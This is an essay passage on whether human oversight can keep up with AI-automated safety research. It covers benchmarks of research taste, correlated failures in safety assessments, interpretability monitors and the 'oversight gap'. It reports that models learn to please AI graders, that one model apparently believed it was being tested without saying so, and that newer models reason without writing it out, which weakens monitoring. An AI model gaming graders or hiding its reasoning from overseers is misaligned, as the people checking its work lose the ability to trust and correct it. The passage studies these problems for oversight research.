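*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had a clear preference. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Almost all the models' results were hard to distinguish statistically from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

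Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match the recorded choice 77% of the time. To estimate this, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't taken part in the original discussion, and counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. On the 50 pairs where one of these researchers had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so the gap between models and people is fairly uncertain.

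Human judgement was a weak standard too. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only strong preferences, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in scores. A model that disagreed with the experts might sometimes have been right, but the benchmark cannot show this.

AI proposals may also look better than they are. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI research proposals with published human work without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest short in expected success. A reviewer who judges proposals by how well they read would therefore tend to overrate those written by AI.

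Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that such weaknesses could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if no AI sabotages the research. When developers train AI on human approval, the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss. Models can also learn to please AI graders. Mowshowitz's impression in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) is that OpenAI's newest model is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when that might not be what the user wanted.

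Research findings can also mislead when combined. Suppose ten studies look for dangerous goals in a new model, and each has a 30% chance of missing them. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss is about 1 in 170,000. But if they all rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all miss the goals when it is false, the chance is at least 1 in 20. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing forms of debate don't solve this problem. These methods split a question into parts and rely on people being able to combine the answers easily, which is the difficult step here.

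Human scientists also share assumptions and make mistakes, and later experiments often correct them. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't always rely on this, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their argument is strongest for AI systems that could do irreversible harm the first time they fail. With less capable systems, a flawed assessment can still do harm, but people can learn from the failures and correct the assessment. Nobody has yet measured how much more prone AI-written safety research is to shared assumptions and mistakes than human research.

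### Looking inside the model

An overseer who could see why a model acted would depend less on how convincing its work looked. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one AI module to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse. Anthropic used this tool before it released Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The training didn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers also checked their findings with other methods.

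Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, now concentrates on tools like this. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate the internal activity of models in use into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind.

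One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning, an easier source of evidence, may be becoming less useful. Overseers can often learn what a model is doing by reading it. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety body, also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

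This is fairly direct evidence that AI could become harder to oversee even if people lost no skill. But recent models from two companies aren't enough to establish a long-term trend, and better tools for reading the models' internal activity might make up for the loss.

### What keeping pace would require

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap by providing better monitoring tools, or widen it by producing more work to oversee.

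Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to a program each week. An AI checker refers 5% of them, or 50, to people for review, and one harmful change gets past both the checker and the reviewers. If the agents start making 10,000 changes a week and everything else stays the same, people will have to review 500 changes, and ten harmful ones will get through. To keep both the workload and the harm constant, the checker would have to refer only 0.5% of changes to people, and the share of changes that are harmful and get through would have to fall by 90%.

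Such improvement is most plausible where a test or proof can determine whether the work is correct. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that language models are making it feasible to prove software correct on a much larger scale. A simple program can check such a proof without being prone to the language model's errors. But somebody still has to specify what the software should do, and a proof won't reveal a requirement that everyone forgot.

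When people can't check work with a test or proof, they need another way to measure how often an AI checker is wrong. They can plant errors in the work, but this shows only how well the checker finds the kinds of errors they thought to plant. Using checkers that rely on different evidence should reduce shared mistakes, but people need to measure how often the checkers make the same mistakes rather than assume that different brands err independently.

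Each new system should also be close enough in ability to one that people have already checked, and developers need enough time to check it before they build the next. A single company can slow down to meet these conditions, but competition gives it a reason not to. METR considers Anthropic's models low-risk mainly because their abilities are limited, which suggests that oversight hasn't yet been tested on the systems that would be hardest to oversee.

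The objection therefore holds for much cognitive work. The OpenAI team could forget how to write code and still control its product if reliable tests, proofs and independent checkers covered everything that mattered. The engineers would still need to know what the product must never do and recognise when a test had failed to catch it doing so. AI assistance has its weakest record so far in these skills, so the engineers have more reason to keep practising them than to write routine code by hand.
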